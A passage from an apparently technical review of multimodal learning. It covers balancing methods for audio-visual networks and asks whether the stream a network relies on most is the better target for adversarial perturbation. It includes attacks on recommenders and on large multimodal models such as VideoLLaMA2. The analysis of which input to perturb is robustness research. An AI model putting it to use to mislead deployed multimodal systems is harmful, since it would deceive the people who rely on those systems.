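This extra noise accounts for much of the method's success. On CREMA-D, accuracy was 51.7% with ordinary training, 59.0% with gradient modulation alone, 60.2% with noise alone, and 61.9% with both. On VGGSound, noise alone raised accuracy from 49.1% to 50.3%, and the full method raised it to 50.6%. The gains in clean accuracy are therefore weak evidence that imbalance was limiting these networks' accuracy.

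OGM also doesn't control much of what matters to an attacker. As published, the coefficient acts on the encoder and not on the output weights $W$, which determine the integration factors. Those factors could grow, since the output layer keeps learning at full speed and has more error left to reduce. The Lipschitz constants can grow too, because nothing in the loss penalises sensitivity to the input. The score uses only clean training examples, so it doesn't measure how robust a stream is.

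OGM-GE reduces the imbalance between streams. On VGGSound, it lowered audio's discrepancy ratio and improved both encoders, the vision encoder more than the audio encoder. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the streams usually still contribute unequally, and that a stream inside the joint network does no better than the best single-stream network.

### Other balancing methods

OGM acts on the gradients, after the network has made its prediction. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a second method that acts on the prediction. During training, it drops the dominant stream's features at random, with a probability that depends on how far ahead that stream is. The network must then predict from the weaker stream, so that stream's encoder and output weights learn from its own errors.

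*Confidence Falls Short* (2026) distinguishes methods that adjust how each stream learns from methods such as ReconBoost, which separate the streams' training. Huang, Wei and colleagues compared several methods on CREMA-D using the same kind of encoder.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Audio branch | Video branch | Gap between branches, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 66.61% | 58.99% | 35.14% | 23.9 |
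| OGM | 68.70% | 56.84% | 39.52% | 17.3 |
| PMR | 66.92% | 57.83% | 38.91% | 18.9 |
| Gradient-Blending | 69.11% | 60.14% | 51.29% | 8.9 |
| InfoReg | 71.90% | 60.03% | 49.65% | 10.4 |
| InfoReg with single-stream losses | 75.71% | 61.63% | 61.22% | 0.4 |

In an additive classifier, one branch's accuracy is roughly the accuracy the network would have if the other stream were missing. The accuracy gap between the branches therefore shows how unequally the network relies on its streams. All of these methods narrow the gap, but the audio branch remains more accurate in every row.

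Gradient-Blending, which Wang, Tran and Feiszli proposed in 2020, gives each stream a classifier and a loss of its own. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{av}\mathcal{L}_{av} + w_a\mathcal{L}_a + w_v\mathcal{L}_v$$

The weights depend on how strongly each classifier overfits. The video loss $\mathcal{L}_v$ stays high until video predicts well on its own, however good the audio is, so the video encoder keeps receiving a useful training signal. In Huang, Wei and colleagues' comparison, the video branch gained 16 points and the audio branch did not get worse. Simply adding single-stream losses to joint training did better still, with 70.81% overall and 55.23% for video, so the extra losses may matter more than the weighting. Neither version directly controls how much weight the joint classifier gives to the improved encoder.

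Prototypical modal rebalance (PMR), from 2023, uses a prototype for each class, a feature vector that represents the class's typical example. It compares the slower stream's features with these prototypes, which gives that stream a training signal that doesn't pass through the joint prediction. PMR also restrains the dominant stream. Its reported effect on CREMA-D varies widely. Huang, Wei and colleagues report a gain of 0.3 points in overall accuracy and *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) reports a gain of 6.3, but *G2D* (Rakib and Bagavathi, 2025) reports a loss of 8.3. All three groups tested PMR against a new method of their own, so the differences may partly reflect how carefully each group tuned it.

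InfoReg is the method with which Huang, Wei and colleagues slowed the audio encoder early in training, in the experiment described earlier. During that early period, it adds a penalty to the loss:

$$P = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w - w_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

Here $w$ denotes the encoder's current weights and $w_{\text{prev}}$ its weights at the end of the previous epoch. The factor $\alpha$ grows with the stream's lead, so the weights of an encoder that is far ahead can't change much in one epoch. The penalty worked best when applied only in the early period, with an accuracy of 71.90%, compared with 69.03% when it was kept on throughout training and 67.22% when it was used only outside the early period. OGM also did as well in the early period alone as over all of training. The video branch gained 14.5 points, and audio also improved by one point.

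Rakib and Bagavathi temporarily freeze the dominant encoder. They first train a teacher network on each stream alone. The joint network then learns to predict the labels and to match the teachers' features and predictions. At first, only the encoder of the stream with the less confident teacher receives gradients, and later both encoders train together. On CREMA-D, this raised overall accuracy from 67.47% to 85.89%. The video branch rose from 27.42% to 72.72% and the audio branch fell from 59.95% to 56.45%, so video became the stronger branch. On VGGSound, the video branch rose from 18.70% to 29.88%, but audio stayed ahead at 39.43%.

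Some of the gain on CREMA-D may come from longer training. The version without a video-only phase trained for 150 epochs and reached 78.63%, whereas the full version trained on video alone for 150 epochs and jointly for another 150.

### A balancing defence for recommender systems

These results all concern clean accuracy. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing*, Shang, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that balancing improves robustness. They attribute the weakness under attack of systems that recommend products using pictures, written descriptions and shoppers' past choices to imbalance, and use training to correct it.

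The tests used five recommenders and two sets of Amazon reviews, Baby (19,445 users and 7,050 products) and Clothing (39,387 users and 23,033 products). The main measure here is Recall@20, the share of a user's held-out choices that appear among the system's top 20 recommendations. It is low even without an attack because the system chooses those 20 from thousands of products.

For a user $u$, a product $i$ that the user chose and a product $j$ that the user did not, the attack raises the ranking loss

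$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted preference and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The attack takes one gradient step and changes the picture and text features at the same time. Each stream has an $\ell_2$ budget of 5% of its features' length. The attack also uses the held-out choices, which a real attacker wouldn't normally know.

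In one example, the attack lowered the picture-based score of a user's chosen product from 2.299 to 0.145, but its text-based score only from 2.227 to 1.590. The text still favoured the product, but not by enough to make up for the damage to the picture score. Shang and colleagues call this mismatch between one stream's loss under attack and the other's lead "modality imbalance". It is different from relying unequally on the two streams when the data are clean.

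Their defence puts the mismatch into the training loss. On Baby, they treat pictures as the sensitive stream. For each sampled training example, PGD looks for a small change to the chosen product's picture features that makes the network represent it more like the rejected product. Let $D_v$ be the resulting fall in the picture-based score and $M_t$ the chosen product's lead over the rejected one in the text-based score. Training adds a multiple of

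$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \max(D_v - M_t,\; 0)$$

The penalty disappears once the text's lead is large enough to offset the damage to the picture score. A network can meet this condition by increasing that lead, as Shang and colleagues intend, or by making the picture score less sensitive. As written, the defence therefore penalises sensitivity, which OGM does not.

The table shows Recall@20 on Baby, with adversarial training, the standard defence, for comparison.

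| Recommender | Ordinary training: clean → attacked | Adversarial training: clean → attacked | Balancing defence: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMGCN | 0.0632 → 0.0300 | 0.0551 → 0.0332 | 0.0618 → 0.0514 |
| VBPR | 0.0664 → 0.0246 | 0.0605 → 0.0357 | 0.0628 → 0.0502 |
| GRCN | 0.0854 → 0.0510 | 0.0777 → 0.0538 | 0.0822 → 0.0602 |
| SLMRec | 0.0745 → 0.0378 | 0.0721 → 0.0533 | 0.0736 → 0.0590 |
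| MMGCL | 0.0801 → 0.0510 | 0.0735 → 0.0637 | 0.0788 → 0.0692 |

The balancing defence raised average recall under attack from 0.039 to 0.058, compared with 0.048 for adversarial training. On Clothing, average recall under attack was 0.029 with ordinary training, 0.034 with adversarial training and 0.037 with the defence. The defence slightly lowered Recall@20 on clean data, by an average of 2.93% on Baby and 1.90% on Clothing. It also did best when Shang and colleagues varied the attack budget from 2.5% to 10% for two of the recommenders on Baby.

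These improvements are substantial, but they don't all support the explanation. After balancing, the attack lowered the picture-based score in the earlier example from 0.587 to 0.266, a fall of 0.321, compared with 2.154 in the ordinary network. The text-based score under attack was 1.142, lower than the ordinary network's 1.590. Scores from two networks aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement in this example looks more like reduced sensitivity to pictures than a stronger text stream.

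The evidence on which stream is more sensitive is also mixed. Shang and colleagues infer this from attacks on single-stream versions of the recommenders, and conclude that pictures are more sensitive on Baby and text on Clothing. The MMGCN results on Baby support this, since the text-only version kept a Recall@20 of 0.0423 under attack while the picture-only version fell to 0.0034. But for VBPR on Baby, the picture-only version kept 0.0256 and the text-only version 0.0164. Text was also slightly more robust than pictures for GRCN on Clothing. Yet VBPR on Baby had the largest proportional gain from the defence, even though the defence strengthened what appears to be its more fragile stream.

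The attack takes a single step, so a stronger attack might reduce recall further. It also changes both streams at once, so it does not test how well the text stream would protect a recommender against an attack on pictures alone.

### Whether equal reliance is the right goal

Wei, Luo and Luo object that balance is the wrong aim when one stream is better than another. On CREMA-D, where audio is the stronger branch in the joint network, they multiplied the audio encoder's gradient by five and accuracy rose. If imbalance were the problem, accuracy should have fallen.

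Their theoretical argument treats the network's output as a weighted average of the streams' predictions, with weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ that sum to 1. Expected squared error is made up of squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. If the streams' errors are uncorrelated, the variance and the ratio of weights that minimises it are

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = w_0^2 V_0 + w_1^2 V_1, \qquad \frac{w_0}{w_1} = \frac{V_1}{V_0}$$

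where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of the two streams' predictions. With variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average then has a variance of 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the noisier stream altogether. The formula assumes uncorrelated errors, which is doubtful for two recordings of the same event, but correlation can make the case for imbalance stronger. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the noisier stream's best weight would be zero.

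The training method follows less rigorously from this average. Wei, Luo and Luo estimate each stream's variance from the entropy of a single prediction and use the estimates to adjust the encoders' gradients. On AVE, a dataset of videos showing 28 kinds of event, the best ratio of dependence on audio to dependence on vision was about 3 rather than 1.

AVE also provides their strongest evidence against balancing, because the two streams differ so much in quality there.

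| Network or training method on AVE | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vision only | 31.40% |
| Audio only | 62.16% |
| Ordinary joint training | 66.15% |
| OGM-GE | 65.62% |
| AGM, another gradient-modulation method | 64.50% |
| PMR | 63.62% |
| Gradient-Blending | 67.40% |
| The imbalanced method | 72.89% |

The three methods that reduced accuracy all adjust how fast the streams learn, and Wei, Luo and Luo think the methods held back the audio. But OGM-GE lowered accuracy by only half a point, and it slightly improved macro F1, a measure that gives every class equal weight. All three methods raised accuracy on the other four datasets in the study. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias*, where they say that methods that strengthen weak streams can easily make dominant streams perform worse.

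A defender of balancing can reply that the weaker stream can be given its own loss without holding back the stronger one. Gradient-Blending improved accuracy on AVE, and the imbalanced method also includes single-stream losses. On CREMA-D, its accuracy rose from 58.83% to 67.20% with those losses alone, to 70.23% with the asymmetric gradients alone, and to 74.45% with both. One further change to the gradients brought it to 76.61%. The objection is therefore much stronger against forcing equal contributions than against training each encoder properly.

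One could also keep balance as the goal but change what the method balances. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection*, trained networks to recognise kitchen activities from video and sound, then tested them in settings absent from training. The balancing method OGM-GE raised accuracy from 76.31% to 77.69% in the familiar settings, but only from 55.06% to 55.71% in the new ones. Gradient-Blending similarly raised it by 1.72 points in the familiar settings and 0.43 in the new ones.

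Li and colleagues blame OGM's score, which can't detect when a stream that classifies well in the training settings depends on features that don't carry over to new ones. Their method gives each encoder two gradients, one for recognising the activity and one for removing clues about which setting the clip came from. It rates the streams separately on each task and slows whichever is ahead on that task. If an encoder's two gradients conflict, the method removes the conflicting part from the gradient of the stronger task. Accuracy in new settings rose to 57.36%, and the gain in familiar settings was about the same as Gradient-Blending's.

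They didn't test attacks, but the same reasoning applies. A method that scores streams by clean accuracy may do little for robustness, because it will slow the training of a robust stream that is ahead and strengthen a fragile one that is behind.

For fixed encoders, the safe-radius theorem shows how to choose robust weights. If both margins are positive, the biases are equal, and the attacker has the same $\ell_2$ budget for whichever single stream they choose, the smaller of the two single-stream bounds is largest when the vulnerability indicators are equal. This happens when each stream's integration factor is inversely proportional to its Lipschitz constant, and both bounds then equal the sum of the streams' solo radii.

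The toy classifier with the score $s = a + 10\,b_1$ shows how far this can be from equal reliance. On an input where both streams favour the right class, the weight on $b_1$ has the following effects:

| Weight on $b_1$ | Contributions of A and B | Change needed in A | Change needed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as before | 4 and 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 20, for equal contributions | 4 and 4 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 1, for equal indicators | 4 and 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

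Giving the streams equal influence makes this network easier to attack through stream B. Cutting B's contribution to a twentieth of A's makes that attack seven times harder.

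## Does reliance predict which stream breaks first?

To test whether a trained network's dominant stream is the better target, researchers must measure how much the network relies on each stream and how much damage an attack on each stream does. Few report both for the same network.

Two of the earlier results, on Kinetics-Sounds and CMU-MOSEI, fit into such a comparison. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, add several more. They attacked sound and vision separately with FGSM, the $\ell_\infty$ version of the fast gradient method. They didn't test their joint networks with a stream removed, but they trained an audio-only and a vision-only network on each dataset, which gives an indirect ranking of reliance.

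| Study and dataset | Stream relied on more | Evidence of reliance | Attack and budget | More damaging attack | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wei and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds | Audio | Removal from the attacked network | PGD, $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 | Audio | Yes |
| Tian and Xu, Kinetics-Sounds | Vision | Separate single-stream networks | FGSM, $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 | Vision | Yes |
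| Tian and Xu, AVE | Vision | Separate single-stream networks | The same | Vision | Yes |
| Tian and Xu, MIT-MUSIC, joined features | Vision | Separate single-stream networks | The same | Vision | Yes |
| Tian and Xu, MIT-MUSIC, added features | Vision | Separate single-stream networks | The same | Audio | No |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, CMU-MOSEI | Text | Removal from other networks | A fraction of feature length | Video | No |

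Only Yang, Wei and colleagues measured reliance and damage on the same network. The reliance and damage rankings match in four of the six rows, but two unrelated rankings of two streams would match half the time, and four of the rows come from one study and use the same pair of encoders. The count is therefore weak evidence, and the individual results are more informative.

### Audio-visual networks

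The dominant stream differs between the two Kinetics-Sounds rows, but in each it is also the better target. Yang, Wei and colleagues used the same kind of encoder for both streams. Tian and Xu used a ResNet18 pretrained on other images to process a single frame, and a smaller network to process six seconds of raw sound. The visual encoder's pretraining may explain why vision dominated in their tests.

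Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, also found that vision mattered more on this dataset. When they masked up to 30% of each clip in one stream at a time, masking vision did more damage, by a margin of 12.3%. Their adversarial attacks change both streams at once, so they don't show which stream is the better target. But the other two studies suggest that when the dominant stream changes, the best target can change too. This is only mild support for attacking the relied-on stream, because the encoders, inputs and budgets also differed.

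Tian and Xu's results allow a closer look. The table gives accuracy for networks that join the two streams' features end to end.

| Network and attack | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams, clean | 88.46% | 72.42% | 70.40% |
| Both streams, audio attacked | 51.92% | 36.40% | 40.55% |
| Both streams, vision attacked | 45.19% | 26.35% | 24.88% |
| Audio only, clean | 59.62% | 35.99% | 29.85% |
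| Audio only, attacked | 0.00% | 1.87% | 1.24% |
| Vision only, clean | 81.73% | 66.08% | 65.17% |
| Vision only, attacked | 11.54% | 18.72% | 17.66% |

At this budget, the audio-only networks are more fragile than the vision-only networks, with accuracy under attack below 2% compared with 12% to 19%. In the joint networks, however, attacking vision did more damage than attacking audio on all three datasets. This suggests that the damage depends on how much a stream contributes as well as how fragile it is.

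The contribution may matter because an attack on one stream leaves the network with only the other to fall back on. An attack on vision leaves clean audio, which is weak here, while an attack on audio leaves clean vision, which alone would give 65% to 82% accuracy. A fairer measure of how badly an attack misleads the network is how far accuracy falls below what the clean stream achieves alone. By that measure, the audio attacks did more harm, leaving the joint networks 25 to 30 points below the vision-only networks, whereas the vision attacks left them 5 to 14 points below the audio-only networks. The audio attacks also did more harm if we measure the shortfalls as percentages, at 36% to 45% compared with 17% to 27% for the vision attacks.

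So attacking vision worked better mainly because the network could do less without it, although audio was easier to turn into evidence against the right answer. However, these figures use separately trained networks to approximate removing a stream, and they could change if a stream were removed from the joint networks.

Stronger attacks make it harder to tell which stream is more vulnerable. The momentum iterative method, a ten-step attack that carries part of each step into the next, reduced accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds to 11.18% when applied to audio and 9.63% when applied to vision. Both figures are so low that the gap has nearly disappeared, and a smaller attack budget would separate the streams better.

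### The fusion function can reverse the ranking

Tian and Xu also compared five ways of combining the streams on MIT-MUSIC, a set of solo recordings of 11 instruments. One method, gating, multiplies each stream's features by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the other stream before combining them. Another, FiLM, multiplies the visual features by a function of the audio features and then adds the audio features.

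| Fusion | Clean | Audio attacked | Vision attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined, $[f_a; f_v]$ | 88.46% | 51.92% | 45.19% |
| Gated, then joined | 89.42% | 45.19% | 43.27% |
| Added, $f_a + f_v$ | 88.46% | 35.58% | 45.19% |
| Gated, then added | 89.42% | 33.65% | 44.23% |
| FiLM | 83.65% | 28.85% | 39.42% |

Vision is the better target when the network joins the features, but audio is better when it adds them. An attacker who ranked the streams by how well each performs alone would choose vision every time and be wrong for three of the five networks.

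The safe-radius theorem may explain this. When a network adds the features, the same output weights apply to both streams, so their integration factors are equal and the more fragile stream has the larger vulnerability indicator. The single-stream results suggest that audio is the more fragile stream. When the network joins the features, each stream has its own output weights, and training can give vision larger ones. The theorem doesn't apply directly to FiLM, but a change to the sound also changes how that network uses the frames, which may be why it did worst under the audio attack.

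True reliance may still be a good predictor. The networks that add features may really depend more on audio, and comparing separately trained networks can't reveal that. The test set also has only 104 videos, so each counts for almost one percentage point. The gap between the two attacks on the gated, joined network is just two videos, while the gaps in the other direction are 10 or 11. On Kinetics-Sounds, which has 3,103 test clips, a gap of 10 points is very unlikely to be chance.

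Researchers sometimes infer which stream a network relies on from the attack results themselves. Tian and Xu call one defended network visually biased because attacking its audio lowered accuracy only from 83.65% to 81.73%, while attacking its vision lowered it to 37.50%. They may well be right, but the same results can't also show that reliance predicts which attack does more damage. Measuring accuracy with each stream removed would provide independent evidence of reliance.

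### Camera, LiDAR and radar

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, used altered images to fool a detector that also used LiDAR. The images could make the detector miss real objects and report false ones. Like Cheng and colleagues, they attacked only the camera, so neither study shows whether a LiDAR attack would do more damage.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* attacks both sensors, one at a time. Its detectors draw flat boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera image, a task called 2D detection. On the Waymo driving dataset, the camera-only model scored 0.322 mAP, the LiDAR-only model 0.238, and the model that merged the sensors at the input 0.361. The camera therefore appears to be the dominant stream, and Kim and Ghosh also remark that camera images typically dominate in 2D detectors. LiDAR usually dominates in 3D detection,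 so which of the two sensors is dominant can depend on the task.

The attacks don't show which sensor is weaker, because the camera budget limits changes in colour values and the LiDAR budget limits how many metres each point can move. The researchers say the two budgets are not directly comparable and plot the damage from each attack separately.

Kim and Ghosh faced the same difficulty in a 2019 experiment with random noise. They added noise with a standard deviation of about 191 to camera pixels, whose values run from 0 to 255, and of 0.15 to the LiDAR coordinates. Noise in one sensor lowered average precision for easily visible cars from 76.41% to 47.41%, while noise in the other left it at about 74%. The published scores don't show which sensor was which. Even if they did, the ranking would hold only for these noise levels.

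The 2026 camera-radar study by Zhou, Wu and colleagues is consistent with the view that the stream a network relies on most breaks first, though it is again hard to match attack budgets between a camera image and a radar return.

### What a budget of 1 allows

An $\ell_2$ budget of 1 permits very different changes to different kinds of data. A 224 by 224 pixel colour frame has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, an attacker can change every value by 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. In a cloud of 20,000 LiDAR points, the same budget lets the attacker move every coordinate by 4 millimetres or one point by a metre.

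A spectrogram records loudness at each frequency and moment, and the effect of changing one of its values depends on the scale. Adding 1 to a value multiplies the sound's amplitude at that point by 2.7 if the values are natural logarithms of amplitude, but by 1.12 if they are decibels.

The choice of norm can also change which stream is more vulnerable. For a linear classifier, Kim and Ghosh derive how much an attack on one source lowers the correct class's score. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the score falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on that source. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, it falls by $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of that source's weight vector. Suppose stream A has 1,000 values with a weight of 0.01 each, and stream B has 10 values with a weight of 0.3 each. An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the score by $10\varepsilon$ through A and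 $3\varepsilon$ through B, but an $\ell_2$ attack lowers it by about $0.32\varepsilon$ through A and $0.95\varepsilon$ through B.

| Budget for each stream | Fall in the score through A | Fall in the score through B |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| $\ell_2$ budget of 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The network is the same in both rows, but the better target is stream A under the $\ell_\infty$ budget and stream B under the $\ell_2$ budget. Stream A is the better target under $\ell_\infty$ because the attacker can alter all 1,000 values by the full amount.

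A common remedy is to express each budget as a percentage of the input's length. This can reverse a ranking too:

| | Audio | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the lead per unit of change | 6 | 2 |
| Length of the input | 20 | 200 |
| Fall in the lead with a budget of 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Fall in the lead with a budget of 1% of length | 1.2 | 4 |

With equal budgets, audio is three times as vulnerable as the image because it is three times as sensitive. If the budgets are instead proportional to each input's length, the image is more than three times as vulnerable as the audio, because it is 10 times as long and so gets 10 times the budget, which outweighs the audio's greater sensitivity.

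Length isn't a neutral measure either. Many networks subtract an average value from each pixel before processing an image. If this subtraction reduced the image's length from 200 to 50, a 1% budget would lower the lead by only 1, and audio would again be the better target. LiDAR coordinates have a similar problem because moving their origin, say from the sensor to the other end of the street, changes their length even though the street is the same.

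Vishwamitra and colleagues propose counting altered elements, which avoids units altogether. In their test of a question-answering network, PGD altered over 96% of the image's elements, whereas their own attack, which deletes elements, needed to remove only 1.16% of the input in the most extreme case. But counting gives one pixel and one word equal weight, even though deleting one word from a ten-word question removes a tenth of the text and deleting one pixel from a photograph removes almost nothing.

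A more useful figure would be the ratio of change sizes at which the attacks do equal damage. In the example above, one unit of change to the audio does as much harm as three units of change to the image. An attacker could weigh this ratio against how hard each change is to make. Researchers could report it without claiming that any particular pair of budgets is fair.

### What feature-space budgets solve and hide

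Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' attack sets its perturbation budgets relative to the features rather than in raw units of pixels or sound, which makes text as easy to perturb as any other stream.

Feature-space attacks leave out the encoders, which may differ in how easily an attacker can change their features by altering the input. These attacks may also use features that no real recording or picture could produce.

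The result can depend on how the network represents its features. Suppose one layer adds 10 to every feature and the next layer subtracts it. The predictions don't change, but the feature vectors between those layers may be much longer, which gives an attack there a larger budget if the budget scales with their length. Testing at a different layer can also change each stream's share of the damage. A feature-space ranking shows which stream the later layers protect least, but it shows which sensor to attack only if the encoders are about equally easy to manipulate.

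### Preference in large multimodal models

Recent work measures which kind of input large multimodal language models follow when the inputs disagree.

In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five such models an image, a sound and a text that each pointed to a different answer, such as three different animals. In each of the test's 8,000 samples, the image was either a photograph or a written statement on a white background, and the sound was either a recording or a spoken statement. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and type of evidence, the most common response was to follow the image.

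The strength of the preference depended on the form of the evidence, so no single ranking of the streams describes these models well. When the sound was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7% of the time if it was a photograph but only 12.7% of the time if it was a written statement. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed the sound 0.9% of the time if it was a real recording and 25.4% of the time if it was a spoken statement.

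*Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when given just images and text, most models clearly preferred one source, often the text. The difference from Piao and colleagues' result may come from the models, the questions or the third stream.

Piao and colleagues suggest that an adversary could place harmful content in the kind of input a model relies on most. This is plausible for an attacker who can replace a whole image or add a sentence to it, because that attack creates the kind of conflict they measured. It doesn't follow that a tiny perturbation of the preferred input works best. The link between preference and adversarial vulnerability is still a conjecture, because their main experiments measure preference, trace it inside the models and try to reduce it, while the image-text study relates preference to performance on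 ordinary visual tasks.

Counting successful attacks in the literature can't easily settle whether the stream a network relies on most breaks first. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 58 of the 65 works with detailed results involve images or video, and only 9 involve audio. Researchers may choose images because they are easy to perturb.

Attacks that alter both streams at once don't isolate the preferred stream either. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used smaller audio-visual networks to create 100 altered clips and showed them to VideoLLaMA2, a large model that takes video and sound. 74 of the clips fooled it, compared with 41 from the best earlier attack. Because both the sound and the frames had changed, the result doesn't show whether changing only one would have been enough.

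### An experiment that could decide

A convincing test would use many networks with the same architecture and training data but different degrees of reliance on each stream. Wu and colleagues have produced such variation by changing learning rates and random starting weights across dozens of networks. Starting to train one encoder before the other would widen the range. For each network, researchers would remove and permute each stream to measure reliance, then find the smallest perturbation of each stream that makes a correct prediction wrong. The typical sizes of these perturbations are $d_a$ for audio and $d_v$ for vision.

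Researchers could then plot $\log(d_a/d_v)$ against how much more the network relies on audio than on vision. If greater reliance makes a stream easier to attack, the points should slope downwards. Changing the units of the sound would multiply every $d_a$ by the same number, which would move all the points up or down together but leave the slope unchanged. Researchers can therefore test whether reliance affects vulnerability without first deciding how to compare the size of a change in sound with the size of a change in an image.

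Deciding which stream breaks first would still require an exchange rate between the budgets. With a realistic rate, the researchers could check whether the better target switches from vision to audio as reliance shifts. If vision remained the better target, reliance would affect the size of the gap but wouldn't help an attacker choose a stream. The researchers should also compare reliance with the loss gradient as a predictor, since an attacker with full access to the network could use the gradient instead.

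Large models may allow a cleaner version of this test. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* reports that researchers can change a model's preference by guiding its internal behaviour, without retraining it. They could keep one model's encoders fixed, steer it towards text and then towards images, and run a new attack on the image each time. If the image became easier to attack as the model came to prefer it, a more fragile encoder could not explain the change.

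## Does balancing change which stream an attacker should perturb?

The most direct test is by Yang, Wei and colleagues, who trained networks on Kinetics-Sounds in ten ways, then removed and attacked each stream in turn. After ordinary joint training, audio was both the dominant stream and the better target. The table gives the results for three balancing methods and for CRMT-JT, their training procedure, which also strengthens the weaker stream. The attacks use PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0.

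| Training method | Clean | PGD on vision | PGD on audio | Vision removed | Audio removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-Blending | 70.4% | 65.6% | 15.7% | 48.3% | 43.0% |
| OGM | 65.1% | 62.4% | 11.6% | 46.3% | 20.7% |
| PMR | 68.9% | 64.9% | 15.2% | 48.4% | 31.5% |
| CRMT-JT | 75.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% | 56.0% | 59.1% |

Audio is the better target in every row. Networks trained with the three balancing methods are about 50 points more accurate under the vision attack than under the audio attack, the same gap as after ordinary joint training.

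The OGM result is weak evidence about balancing, because OGM did not balance this network. With OGM, removing audio still lowered accuracy by 26 points more than removing vision did, compared with 25 points after joint training. OGM has had little effect elsewhere too. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that the gains from methods like OGM largely disappear with a different optimizer, and that gradient modulation cannot undo a bias that forms early in training.

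Gradient-Blending is a better test because it nearly evened out the network's reliance on the two streams. Attacking audio still lowered accuracy by 54.7 points, about as much as the 53.3 points after joint training. The vision stream had improved a great deal, and with audio removed, the network reached 43.0%, up from 23.0% after joint training. But with audio under attack, it reached only 15.7%, up from 11.0%. Most of the 20-point improvement therefore disappeared when the attacker turned the sound into evidence for a wrong class.

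With CRMT-JT, the network relied slightly more on vision than on audio. An attacker who used the removal test to choose a target would have attacked vision and lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, while attacking audio lowered it by 43.1 points. CRMT-AT, the version with adversarial training, relied even more on vision, with 54.7% accuracy when vision was missing and 62.6% when audio was missing. Audio was still the better target, with 46.4% accuracy under attack compared with 69.8% for vision.

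This comparison is an interpretation of the published table, which Yang, Wei and colleagues use to show that CRMT makes networks more robust. They don't discuss the change in the dominant stream. The evidence comes from one dataset and one budget, with no error bars. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) gives an idea of the likely variation. Over five training runs on Kinetics-Sounds, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.79 points for OGM-GE and 0.38 for another balancing method, MMPareto. Robust accuracy may vary more. Chance could explain the difference between OGM and joint training, and perhaps the 3-point tilt towards vision in CRMT-JT, but it is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap between the two attacks.

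The attack budget is a bigger limitation. Under the audio attack, the three balanced networks' accuracy is between 12% and 16%, so it has little room to fall further. A smaller budget might show that some of the balancing methods made the audio harder to attack. The usual problem of matching budgets across streams also applies.

### How far reliance has to tilt

The vulnerability indicator explains how reliance can even out while the target stays the same. It multiplies a stream's integration factor $c$ by the Lipschitz constant $\tau$ of its margin, so by the single-stream bounds audio is the weaker stream as long as

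$$\frac{c_a}{c_v} > \frac{\tau_v}{\tau_a}$$

Suppose the audio margin can move three times as far as the vision margin for the same size of input change. The target then depends on the integration factors as follows:

| Audio's integration factor ÷ vision's | Audio's indicator ÷ vision's | Weaker stream |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Audio |
| 1 | 3 | Audio |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | Audio |
| 1/3 | 1 | Neither |
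| 1/4 | 0.75 | Vision |

In this example, making the integration factors equal halves audio's disadvantage, but audio remains the target. The target would change to vision only if training gave vision more than three times audio's integration factor, and a method that aims for equality will stop well short of that.

The same holds if balance means that both streams contribute equally to the lead. The attacker should then perturb the stream with the smaller solo radius, which is the safe radius a stream would have if it made the prediction alone. If the solo radii are equal, neither stream is a better target.

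The threefold figure is only an illustration, and retraining can change the Lipschitz constants as well as the weights. Attacks on vision lower the score by 2.7 points in the jointly trained network, 4.0 with PMR, 4.8 with Gradient-Blending and 7.6 with CRMT-JT. Vision may have become a slightly better target because the output layer gave it more weight, because its encoder became more sensitive, or both. Yang, Wei and colleagues mapped the indicators for joint training, adversarial training and CRMT, but not for the three balancing methods, so we can't tell these causes apart from their results.

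### Attacks on both streams at once

Balancing might make the whole network harder to attack even if it doesn't change which stream an attacker should target. Yang, Wei and colleagues also used PGD to attack both streams together, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, on three datasets. One was UCF101, which contains short videos of 101 human actions. Its two streams were a colour frame and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames.

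| Training method | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
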